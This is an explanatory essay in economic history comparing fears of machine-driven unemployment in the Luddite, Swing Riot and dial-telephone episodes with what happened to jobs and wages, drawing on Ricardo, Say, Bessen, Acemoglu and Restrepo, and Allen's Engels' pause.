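# Fear of machine unemployment from the Luddites to the dial telephone, compared with what happened to jobs

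## The three episodes and the terms used to discuss them

Fear of machine unemployment is the worry that labour-saving machinery will take people's work away faster than they can find other work. It is much older than the factory. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) begins its history of the idea with Aristotle, who remarked that if a shuttle could weave by itself, master workmen would have no need of servants. Machine breaking here means workers' destruction of machines as a protest or a way of bargaining. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the first major recorded case in England came in 1675, when weavers in a poor part of London rioted for four days and burned new looms on which one man could supposedly do the work of nearly twenty.

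The fear has come in episodes since then. Three of them let us compare what people expected with what happened to jobs: the Luddite attacks of 1811 to 1817 and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1832, both in England, and the controversy over the dial telephone in the United States between the world wars.

The Luddites were textile workers, most of them skilled, in the English Midlands and North. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield 2004) dates their campaign from March 1811 to April 1817 and describes it as most intense in the first three years. They smashed an estimated thousand stocking frames (hand-worked knitting machines), according to the knitting-history site Knitting Together. The government eventually sent about thirteen thousand troops against them, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

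The Swing Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across the countryside. Farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires, attacked officials and broke threshing machines, which took over the labourers' main winter work of separating grain from its husk. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

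The American episode centred on the telephone exchange, where operators, nearly all of them young women, connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1919 AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began adopting mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that operators made up roughly 2 per cent of the American female workforce in 1920; 32 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's Bell system had dial service by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

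| Episode | Dates | Machine | Workers affected | Form of protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, English Midlands and North | 1811–1817 | Wide knitting frames, shearing frames, steam looms | Framework knitters, cloth finishers (croppers), cotton weavers | Machine breaking, threatening letters, petitions |
| Swing Riots, rural England | 1830–1832 | Threshing machines | Farm labourers who threshed by hand in winter | Arson, machine breaking, threatening letters, attacks on officials |
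| Dial telephone, United States | 1919–1940 (last exchange 1978) | Mechanical switching with rotary dials | Local telephone operators | Public and press debate, congressional hearings |

The machines threatened a different kind of work in each episode. Framework knitters had by law to serve a seven-year apprenticeship, so a machine that an untrained worker could run threatened the value of years of training. Threshing was seasonal, and a labourer who lost it was still a farm labourer the following summer, though Caprettini and Voth note that it had supplied up to half of his winter income. Operating a switchboard was a whole job, but women often held it only briefly. Turnover was up to 40 per cent a year according to AT&T's internal memos, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. A figure of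 2 per cent of the female workforce therefore understates how many young women would ordinarily have held the job at some point.

### Technological unemployment

Neither the Luddites nor the Swing rioters had a term for the general problem. Nineteenth-century writers occasionally called it "the machinery question" and otherwise used longer phrases. Küsters and Schneider think Sumner Slichter, an economist at Cornell University, probably coined "technological unemployment" in an article for *The New Republic* of 8 February 1928. Slichter had seen large falls in factory and railroad employment in government figures, and he distinguished two causes, the business cycle and technical progress. He thought the violent swings of the cycle had until then hidden the effect of technical progress. He also thought the cycle was coming under control, so he expected technological unemployment to remain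 as a permanent problem.

The magazine's editors agreed with him in the same issue, in a passage that the contemporary book *The new industrial revolution and wages* reproduces. Eighteen days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", which History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* quotes at the start. A panic had begun, meaning a wave of public alarm, whether or not it was justified.

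Many writers credit the term to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who adopted it two years later. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he defined technological unemployment as the joblessness that arises when people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Under this definition, the joblessness can end when new uses catch up, even if all the machines remain. Keynes expected this to happen. He called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in the progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. Slichter and Keynes used the term for the same mechanism but disagreed about how long the unemployment would last.

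The definition also leaves open who is out of work. Küsters and Schneider read all 153 articles that mention the term in twelve major economics journals and found that most of the definitions were brief and imprecise. Their main complaint is that economists can cite the same study as proof or as refutation of technological unemployment, for example when one occupation lost work after a new machine came in but national unemployment did not change. Küsters and Schneider propose that writers always state the scale (aggregate, occupational or individual) and the duration.

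### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "machines taking jobs" can mean at least four things. The mildest is that a trade shrinks, so that fewer people work as croppers or telephone operators than before. The second is that the incumbents, the people who held the job when the machine arrived, end up worse off. This does not follow from the first, because they might move to something as good. The third is that the entrants, the later cohorts who would have taken the job had it still existed, find fewer jobs or worse ones. The fourth is that total employment falls.

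Küsters and Schneider propose a scheme that covers the trade, the individual worker and the total, but has no separate term for entrants. Feigenbaum and Gross do distinguish entrants, studying later generations of young women separately from incumbent operators and using different data for each group.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Take a town with 1,000 workers, of whom 100 make rope by hand for 20 shillings a week. A new machine needs only ten people to run it, and the other 90 ropemakers lose their jobs. Seventy of them find work elsewhere in the town at 14 shillings a week, and 20 never work again. Cheaper rope helps the boatyards and other employers to expand, and jobs outside the rope trade rise from 900 to 990 over ten years. Economists call this kind of offset compensation. In the same ten years, 200 older people in those other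 trades retire and 220 young people start work in them, 20 of whom come from nearby villages. The young people start on the same pay as beginners earned before the machine.

The rope trade has shrunk from 100 people to ten. The original hundred used to earn 20 shillings each and now average less than 12, counting the 20 who earn nothing. The first two claims are therefore true. The claims about entrants and total employment are false, because the young have had no trouble finding a first job at the usual pay and the town still has 1,000 people in work: ten in rope, 70 former ropemakers, 700 who were always in other trades, and 220 newcomers. A visitor could report either a disaster or no change, depending on whether they asked about the ropemakers or compared total employment.

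If the ropeworks instead stopped hiring but kept all 100 workers until they retired, none of those workers would lose anything. Any harm would fall on sixteen-year-olds who had never made a rope and might not know they had lost something.

The people in the three episodes did not all make the same claim. Slichter wrote about unemployment across the country. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire complained about their own pay and about employers who hired workers without a full apprenticeship. A figure for total employment does not address the knitters' complaints.

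### What the records can show

Each claim needs different evidence. Repeated counts of workers by occupation are enough to show that a trade has shrunk. Finding out what happened to incumbents is much harder, because a researcher has to follow the same people after they leave the trade. Measuring the effect on entrants requires comparing young people in places with and without the machine.

Very little of this exists for the Luddite years. Britain took a census from 1801, but the occupational figures that Caprettini and Voth draw from it distinguish only agriculture, trade and everything else, so they can't be used to trace croppers or knitters. Pay is better documented. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, consider the collapse of wages in handloom weaving (weaving cloth on hand-worked looms, mostly at home) beyond dispute, although economic historians still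 argue about real wages in the economy as a whole. But a wage series for weavers leaves out anyone who had already given up weaving. The record of protest is also incomplete. Griffin points out that threats and grumbling rarely made it into the archive, and that newspapers were more likely to report attacks near large towns.

More evidence survives for Swing, largely because of parish returns. Under the Poor Laws, parishes paid for the relief of their own poor, and some of the resulting figures survive. Caprettini and Voth work with 9,674 parishes. They have spending on poor relief in 1803 for 1,251 of them, and winter unemployment in 1834 for 595, or about 6 per cent. The unemployment figures date from four years after the riots broke out, so they cannot show a change. Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so Caprettini and Voth collected 549 newspaper advertisements that mentioned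 one, from 466 parishes, and added the machines described in county surveys of farming. This measure misses any machine that no one advertised or surveyed, and they accept that it is noisy. All of this evidence concerns parishes, so it cannot be used to follow a labourer from one job to the next.

The dial telephone is much better documented than the other two episodes. Census returns for the whole American population survive, person by person, for 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940, and researchers have coded them into 283 occupations, one of which is telephone operator. Engineers switched an exchange from operators to dial equipment in a few minutes, which the industry called a cutover. Local papers nearly always reported the date because subscribers had to know when to start dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross used a 1937 company list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the first cutover in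 332 cities out of a panel of 2,922. The remaining cities serve as a comparison group, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the dial from other changes in young women's work in those decades.

Feigenbaum and Gross could also follow individual operators from one census to the next. This had been difficult because most women changed their surname at marriage. To link the records, they used family trees from FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where descendants attach census entries to their ancestors. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, between a sixth and a fifth of the operators they began with. They then reweighted the sample to make it more representative.

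Even these records have gaps. In the 1940 census, a woman who lost her job in 1931 and found another in 1933 looks much like one who was never out of work, and there is less information on wages than on jobs. Still, only the American case has direct evidence on both incumbents and entrants, so some of its apparent differences from the English cases may come from the records rather than the machines.

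### Four views of the episodes

Scholars have drawn four broad conclusions from this history, and a person could hold more than one of them. Optimists believe the fears were mistaken because cheaper goods and new industries replace the lost work. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, accordingly discuss unemployment as a short-run danger that may precede long-run benefits. Acemoglu and Johnson reply that the short run can last a generation, as it did for Britain's cotton weavers, whose real wages did not rise for decades. Binfield and Griffin doubt that machinery itself was the issue and treat Luddite machine breaking largely as a struggle over wages and how employers used machines. Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, studies the economic narratives themselves, popular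 stories that in his account spread from person to person like a disease, change how people act and vote, and so help to drive booms and slumps.

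## The view that fears of machine unemployment were mistaken

The optimists' view developed in the same years as the machine breaking. In *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say accepted that a new machine puts some people out of work at once, but argued that because the product becomes cheaper, more people usually end up employed than before. J. R. McCulloch went further in *The Principles of Political Economy*. In February 1830, six months before the Swing Riots began, he claimed that machines which supply the usual goods at lower cost "cannot occasion the least injury to the labourer". David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* gives one of the clearest short accounts of much the same belief, which he had held for years and had recently given up.

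One of Say's examples was the printing press. He reckoned that a journeyman printer did the work of 200 copyists, so 199 of every 200 copyists lost their jobs. But printed books were cheap and easy to read, more people took to writing them, and before long there were more printers than there had been copyists. Counting type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers as well, he guessed that the book trades of his own day employed 100 times as many people as before printing. By his figures, printers could outnumber the old copyists only if people bought more than 200 times as many books.

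### How the work comes back

Compensation can happen in several ways, the simplest being through cheaper goods. A machine cuts the cost of making cloth, competition between makers brings the price down, and people buy more cloth. If they buy enough, the trade needs more workers even though each yard takes less work. McCulloch thought this was the normal result for goods in general use, because most buyers are working people who cannot afford as much as they would like. He imagined improvements cutting the price of cottons by nine-tenths, and expected sales to grow hugely. He believed that every earlier invention in the cotton trade had led employers to hire more workers.

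Even if nobody wanted any more cotton, McCulloch argued, a buyer who used to spend ten pounds on it would now spend one and have nine left over. If he spent the nine pounds, somebody would have to make what he bought, and if he lent them, the borrower would spend them. Ricardo's earlier view relied on the same step. In his example, a machine lets the same number of workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many. Half the stocking makers are then surplus, but the capital that used to pay them still exists, and its owner has every reason to hire people to make something else.

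Higher spending elsewhere is a less direct remedy than a bigger market for stockings. It helps discharged stocking makers only if buyers spend the money on things that take labour to make, and if the stocking makers can do the new work and get to it. McCulloch acknowledged that the transfer would take time but did not say how much.

If competition is weak and the price does not fall, the saving stays with the machine's owner as profit. The owner can reinvest it in new workshops, which need workers. Ricardo kept this part of the argument even after he changed his mind about the rest. He thought cheaper goods would make it easier for capitalists to save, and that their annual savings would soon create a larger fund for employing people than the one the machine had reduced. But he also thought that as a country grows richer and wages rise, its capitalists put a larger share of each new pound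 into machinery, so the demand for labour grows more slowly than capital does.

Building the machines also creates work. Say wrote that when a city lays water pipes, the water-carriers lose income, but carpenters, masons, smiths and paviours find work on the conduits. The Swiss economist Sismondi doubted that such gains could make up for the lost jobs. He imagined a machine that made cottons 5 per cent cheaper and put every cotton spinner and weaver in England out of work, while the money that buyers saved would employ only a twentieth of them. McCulloch replied that Sismondi had overlooked the workers who build the machines. If a machine costs £20,000, lasts one year, and does what used to take £21,000 of wages, then 20 workers in every 21 must now be building machines, and the last one can make whatever buyers purchase with their savings.

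McCulloch also considered a machine that lasts ten years. With profits at 10 per cent, its owner needs £2,000 a year in profit and must set aside £1,254 a year to replace it, so the year's cloth sells for £3,254 instead of £22,000. Machine builders have much less work, but buyers can spend about six-sevenths of what they used to pay for the cloth on other goods.

This is correct as accounting, since the money that used to pay the weavers must go to machine builders, to the owner or back to the buyers. But it may not reach the weavers. Say wrote that building machines gives work to the same people the machines put out of work, yet in his own example the water-carriers would have had to become masons or smiths.

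Say, McCulloch and Ricardo said least about new products as a source of jobs, and Mokyr and colleagues think the economists of the time essentially missed it. The children of handloom weavers could work in cotton mills, but they could also become engineers or telegraph operators, and nobody in 1812 could have predicted the job of telegraph operator. Economists now call the appearance of new tasks for people reinstatement. The telephone operators who lost work to the dial had held a job that did not exist before the telephone. Because nobody can name such jobs in advance, the case for expecting them rests on past experience, which is a poor guide to how soon or where they will appear.

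### The lump-of-labour argument

Optimists often say that people who fear machines commit the "lump of labour" fallacy. ITIF (2013), a technology think tank in Washington, describes the fallacy as the idea that there is only a limited amount of work to be done. Written out in full, the reasoning they have in mind goes like this:

1. The amount of goods and services that people want is fixed.
2. A machine lets fewer workers produce that amount.
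3. Employers do not share out the remaining work by shortening everyone's hours.
4. Therefore some people lose their work for good.

If people's wants were fixed, labour-saving machines would reduce total employment. Optimists accept that machines save labour but deny that wants are fixed. Ricardo cited Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits a person's desire for food, while the desire for buildings, dress and furniture has no certain boundary. If wants can grow, the labour that a machine saves in one trade is available for others, and the machine need not reduce total employment.

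McCulloch expected that if workers suddenly produced twice as much, they would consume more and also take more time for instruction and amusement. Something like this happened. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates that annual hours per employee in the industrial West fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. People took part of the gain as shorter hours, so employment could hold up without total hours rising as fast as output per hour.

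The argument therefore refutes the claim that saving labour must reduce the number of jobs in the long run. It does not prove that wants will grow fast enough in any particular decade, or that the new jobs will suit the people who lost the old ones. A cropper in 1812 could expect to lose his living without believing in a fixed lump of labour, if he believed that employers would soon want fewer croppers and that no other trade would pay him as well.

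The same limit applies to a popular version of the case. According to the Aspen Institute's *New Luddite Fears Are Misplaced*, if new technology really cut jobs, everyone would be out of work by now. This is a good reply to the claim that machines always reduce total employment, but it is compatible with the claim that they sometimes do so for twenty or thirty years.

### The price case in numbers

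Whether cheaper goods bring work back to the same trade depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 1.5 per cent.

Let A be the yards of cloth that one worker makes in a day, w the daily wage and p the price of a yard. Assume for now that labour is the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to it. Then:

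p = w / A

The number of jobs, L, is the quantity sold, Q, divided by the output of each worker:

L = Q / A

If the elasticity is the same at every price, Q = k × p^(−e), where k is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Substituting the first equation into this, and the result into the second, gives:

L = k × w^(−e) × A^(e−1)

A machine that halves the labour needed to make a yard of cloth doubles A. If the wage stays the same, this multiplies jobs in the trade by 2^(e−1). The table applies this formula to a trade that starts with 1,000 workers.

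| Elasticity e | Cloth sold, as a multiple of before | Jobs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 507 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 707 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1,414 |
| 2.13 | 4.38 | 2,189 |

A machine that halves the labor needed for each yard of cloth adds jobs to the trade if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and cuts them if it is below 1. Faster technical change makes the rise or fall happen sooner but does not determine which one happens.

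The assumption that labour is the only cost makes the optimists' case look stronger. Suppose that labour makes up half the price of cloth and raw cotton the other half. Halving the labour then cuts the price by a quarter instead of half. With e at 1.5, sales rise by 54 per cent, each yard takes half the work, and jobs fall from 1,000 to about 770. Keeping all 1,000 workers would require an elasticity of about 2.4. The optimists' result is most likely to hold where the machine lowers the whole price of the product, not just one part of it.

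### Cotton cloth in the United States

James Bessen (2019) derives the same rule, that the effect on jobs is the elasticity minus one, in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* and applies it to two centuries of American textile production. His longer working paper, *Automation and Jobs* (2017), sets out the data. He counted yards of cotton cloth, including an estimate for cloth that households made in 1820, and later added synthetic fibres. He divided output by the number of production workers and their hours to get productivity, and added net imports to output to get consumption.

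Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Employment therefore grew for most of that century, when machines were making their fastest gains over hand methods. It later fell, from about 350,000 production workers in 1950 to 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011.

Productivity grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, so it cannot explain the reversal on its own. Bessen argues that demand became less responsive to price. He puts the elasticity of demand for cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, and calls these very rough estimates. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. Bessen explains the change in a summary for general readers, also called *Automation and jobs*. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set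 of clothes and could buy a second when prices fell. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, so further price cuts sold little extra cloth.

An invented example shows why this makes jobs first rise and then fall. Suppose buyers have uses for ten yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from nothing to ten shillings a yard, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. They buy two yards at eight shillings, five yards at five shillings and eight yards at two shillings. If labour is the only cost, all their spending goes to wages, so the wage bill rises from 16 shillings to 25 and then falls back to 16 as the price drops. If the wage per worker stays the same, employment also rises and then falls. Bessen proves that several common distributions of these values, including the normal and lognormal, also give an elasticity above 1 at high prices and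 below 1 at low ones.

With productivity as its only changing input, his model accounts for more than 98 per cent of the variation in cloth consumption per head. The assumption about prices also held up well for cotton: over the years for which he has both series, output per hour and the ratio of wages to cloth prices moved almost in step. Still, cloth consumption and productivity both rose over a very long period, and many curves would fit two such series well. Growth in the American population also created mill jobs that did not depend on the price of cloth. Bessen allows for this by multiplying demand per head by the number of people, but the hundredfold rise in consumption cannot all be attributed to cheaper cloth.

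Trade also explains part of the fall in jobs. Bessen compared actual job losses with those his model predicts from productivity and demand alone. By this measure, technology accounts for 238,000 of the 334,000 jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, or 71 per cent, but only 35 per cent of those lost after 1995. He attributes most of the recent losses to the collapse of American clothing manufacture under foreign competition, which left the mills with fewer customers.

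A larger difficulty in judging the Luddites' fears is that these figures are American. Bessen estimates that households making cotton cloth in 1820 did the work of only 5,600 full-time workers, so his series follows an industry that had few hand workers to displace. Britain had far more, and Acemoglu and Johnson write that several hundred thousand skilled weavers were displaced there within a few decades. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of factory weaving jobs rose because sales grew fiftyfold. But a count of factory jobs starts near zero and leaves out the people who wove at home, so it can rise while the total number of weavers falls.

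### What Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth conclude

Mokyr and colleagues compare economists' predictions from the 1760s to the 1930s with what happened later. Some were very pessimistic. Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he hoped never to see sawmills and similar machines, because they would shut thousands of people out of useful work. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later headed the American government's labour statistics bureau, expected machines to keep displacing workers faster than new jobs were created. Others at the time disagreed, including Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, who argued in 1939 that machines had little to do with the unemployment of the Depression.

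They conclude that predictions of widespread technological unemployment were "by and large, wrong". They find no sign that machines left large numbers of people out of work for long during the Industrial Revolution. Critics of the factories at the time complained of long hours and bad conditions, which would be odd if the main problem had been a shortage of work. By the late nineteenth century, the machinery question had largely disappeared from mainstream economics. They argue that mass unemployment didn't last partly because machines could replace only certain human activities, and partly because factories created new work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants.

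This evidence is indirect, because nobody counted the unemployed in Britain in 1815. Mills could also overwork some people while others in the next village had too little to do. The claim is much better supported for the whole economy over a century than for any single trade or decade.

Mokyr and colleagues accept that mechanisation hurt many workers in the short run. After 1815, they write, factories quite rapidly wiped out the small workshops of the handloom weavers and framework knitters, and the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. They cite an estimate by the economic historian Charles Feinstein that average real wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s. By many estimates, they add, labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the growth in productivity. In a summary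 of the paper for the LSE's business blog, they write that the case for pessimism about the period is stronger on wages than on unemployment.

They write that the Luddites' fear that machinery would impoverish workers did not come true, which is hard to reconcile with these concessions. The claim is fair for British workers as a class by the later nineteenth century, but not for the framework knitters whose incomes fell.

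### Whether the displaced recovered

Many of the optimists' facts are totals measured over decades, which can hide losses to particular workers. In the invented rope town, the total held steady while the former ropemakers stayed poorer. Acemoglu and Johnson make the same point. They quote Mokyr and colleagues' concession about the working lifetime and ask how long workers must wait if they gain from machines "ultimately".

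*What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026), from the Stone Center, a research centre at MIT, restates the objection by comparing the money wages of handloom weavers and cotton factory workers. In 1806 the weavers earned about twice as much as the factory workers. By 1820 they earned 25 per cent less, and their wages went on falling. A weaver who left his loom for a mill job would still have counted as employed, but he could have been much worse off than in 1806. Bessen finds that factory wages themselves stagnated for decades before they rose sharply.

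Jean-Baptiste Say thought the harm would be mild because inventors build machines slowly and employers adopt them even more slowly, which gives workers time to prepare. This is true of some machines and places but not others. The Bell system took decades to convert to dial, but each exchange switched over all at once.

Mokyr and colleagues reply that the transition was largely over within one generation. The weavers' children did not have to become weavers, and they found other work. This is an answer for people entering the workforce, but for those already in the trade, a generation is the rest of their working lives. Clague made the same point more bluntly in 1935, writing that age and death would in time remove the surplus of older workers.

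Say and Ricardo also argued that a country that rejected machines would lose work to other countries. In 1789 cotton spinners in Normandy destroyed the new spinning jennies. Say argued that if they had kept the machines out, everybody would have bought foreign cotton, France would have lost its whole cotton industry, and the spinners would have been even worse off. He wrote that most of them eventually found work in the new factories. Ricardo warned that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, and that this capital would then employ no one at home. This is a strong argument against banning machines in a single country, but it gives no reason to think that the spinners ended up earning as much as before, and Say gave no figures on their earnings.

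The last reply is that governments can help workers where the market does not. Mokyr and colleagues expect that some classes of workers may need income supplements, and they suggest that the state might provide more food, housing, education and health care. Bessen does not expect mass unemployment, so he thinks policy should mainly help people move between occupations and places. Say had already written that new machines did less harm partly because they arrived slowly, which gave the authorities time to find a remedy. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that people who lost their trades during the Industrial Revolution got little help from government.

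## The view that machines can harm workers for a generation

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, arguing that machinery could lessen that demand and that the workers' opinion that it could was "not founded on prejudice and error". He used the example of an invented business whose owner builds a machine, keeps his whole profit and dismisses more than half his workers.

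### Ricardo's arithmetic

Ricardo imagined a capitalist who farms and also makes other necessities, with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and goods with which he pays his workers for a year. He makes a 10 per cent profit on his capital, so in that year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and goods. He keeps £13,000 to pay them again and lives on the remaining £2,000. Ricardo called the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

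The next year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. He pays out £13,000 as usual, but ends the year with only £7,500 of food and goods and a machine worth £7,500. Including his buildings and tools, he owns £22,000, which equals his old capital plus his usual profit, so he is no poorer. But he cannot pay wages with the machine, and after taking his £2,000 to live on, he has only £5,500 left for wages. To convert these sums into numbers of workers, the table assumes a wage of £26 a year, which Ricardo did not specify.

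| | Before the machine | While building it | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at the start of the year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Stock for paying wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Workers employed at £26 a year | 500 | 500 | about 210 |
| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

With the machine's help, 210 workers need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods to replace their own wages and yield the same £2,000 profit. The capitalist may gain, because that profit will buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper. Ricardo wrote that he had earlier assumed gross produce must rise whenever net produce did. In this example, net produce stays the same, but gross produce, which wages come out of, falls by half.

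Ricardo argued that dismissing workers reduced demand, because they had been part of it. In his example, farmers give corn to a clothier in return for cloth, and the clothier pays his workmen with the corn. With fewer workmen he needs less corn, so the farmers can no longer buy as much cloth from him. This was his answer to optimists who would say that people still want as much cloth as before, so somebody must make it.

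The result depends on how the capitalist pays for the machine. In Ricardo's example, he builds it with labour that would otherwise have produced next year's wages. If he had instead saved his profits for about four years to pay for it, the £13,000 would still have been there for the workers. Ricardo conceded this, writing that he had supposed a sudden discovery to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb newly saved capital. He also accepted that nobody need lose work if the machine is productive enough for the new net produce to match the old gross produce. By his reasoning, workers are at risk from machines that are worth building but add little to total output.

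The Oxford economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), denied that machinery frequently reduces a country's gross produce. He noted that British output of cotton cloth for the home market had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, as the power loom spread. These figures are good evidence that cloth output did not fall, but they do not show what happened to the weavers, whose earnings could fall even as the mills produced more cloth.

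Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. Early in his career, he had seen machines take over spinning and the displaced spinners find work at the loom. From 1819 he sat on a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, at a time when weavers were protesting about their pay. The evidence is circumstantial. The chapter contains no wage figures and does not mention handloom weavers, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo had rejected a similar argument from the English economist John Barton in 1817.

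### The task model

Ricardo's example assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock set aside the year before, an idea that economists later abandoned. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. They treat production as a list of tasks, which for a shirt might include spinning, weaving, dyeing and selling. Machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. In their model, automation moves particular tasks from people to machines, and other inventions create new tasks for people. Older models usually treat new technology as something that makes workers or machines better at everything they do.

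The central equation concerns total pay, which economists call the wage bill:

wage bill = value of output × labour's share of that value

In the simplest version, each task always receives the same share of spending, so labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose an economy's output takes ten tasks of equal weight, and people do eight of them and machines do two. If output is worth £1,000, the wage bill is £800. Machines then take over two more tasks.

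| Case | Tasks people do | Value of output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 of 10 | £1,000 | £800 |
| Machines take two tasks and output rises 10% | 6 of 10 | £1,100 | £660 |
| Machines take two tasks and output rises 50% | 6 of 10 | £1,500 | £900 |
| Output has risen 10%, and two new tasks for people replace two old machine tasks | 8 of 10 | £1,100 | £880 |

The fall in labour's share from 80 to 60 per cent is the displacement effect. Higher output also raises the demand for people in the six tasks they still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. The last row adds reinstatement, in which people take on new tasks. These would normally raise output as well, so £880 is a low estimate.

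The wage bill falls whenever output grows too little to make up for labour's smaller share. Here output must rise by a third, since 60 per cent of £1,333 is £800. How much it rises depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the people it replaces. Let c be the cost of doing a task by hand divided by the cost of doing it by machine, and let s be labour's share. If the economy's stocks of capital and labour are fixed, automating one more small task lowers the wage bill when:

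ln(c) < 1 / s

When s is 0.8, hand work must cost about three and a half times as much as machine work for the machine to raise total pay. A machine that only halves the cost of the task raises output but lowers total pay.

Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about brilliant inventions than about what they call "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little. They suggest automated customer service as an example. Ricardo's machine is similar because it replaces more than half the workers and leaves the owner's profit unchanged.

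The same forces affected American farming. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of the value added in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent between about 1850 and 1870. But the economy was shifting towards industry, where labour's share was higher and rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this rise to new factory jobs and conclude that overall demand for labour grew.

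They also estimate that displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35 per cent. They infer both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital cannot explain. A rise in firms' power over prices could also lower that share and be mistaken for automation, although they report that their estimates agree with separate measures of automation and new tasks.

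Their equations track total pay, but they do not determine how much of a fall comes from lower wages and how much from fewer jobs, or how long people must wait for new tasks. Only the historical record can show whether the wait has ever lasted a generation.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described the English working class of 1844 as poor despite great increases in output. *Engels’ pause* (Allen, 2009) named the period after him. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent, while the average real wage (what pay could buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

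| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Someone who started work at 20 in 1800 was 50 before average real wages began to grow. Over the same decades labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about 50, and the share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40.

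Allen assembled these series from the work of other economic historians. He took output from estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, which exist only for 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860, and interpolated the years between. He divided output by census-based counts of the working population. He took wages from Charles Feinstein's series of manual workers' earnings, adjusted them for price changes, and raised them by 14 per cent to allow for the higher incomes of salaried and self-employed people. He calculated profits as what remained of national income after wages and rent.

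With this method, any error in output or wages also distorts the profit figures. Allen made no allowance for a longer working year, and he accepts that some of the rise in output per worker may reflect longer or harder work.

Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. After 1800, new technology allowed each worker to produce more, which had much the same effect as adding workers, who would have needed workshops, houses and streets. Employers could not easily make do with less capital. He estimates that in 1810 a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would have made employers increase capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. Owners of scarce capital could therefore claim more of the gains, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

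The higher profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Household budgets indicate that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from landlords and capitalists. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the nineteenth century capital had caught up with technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

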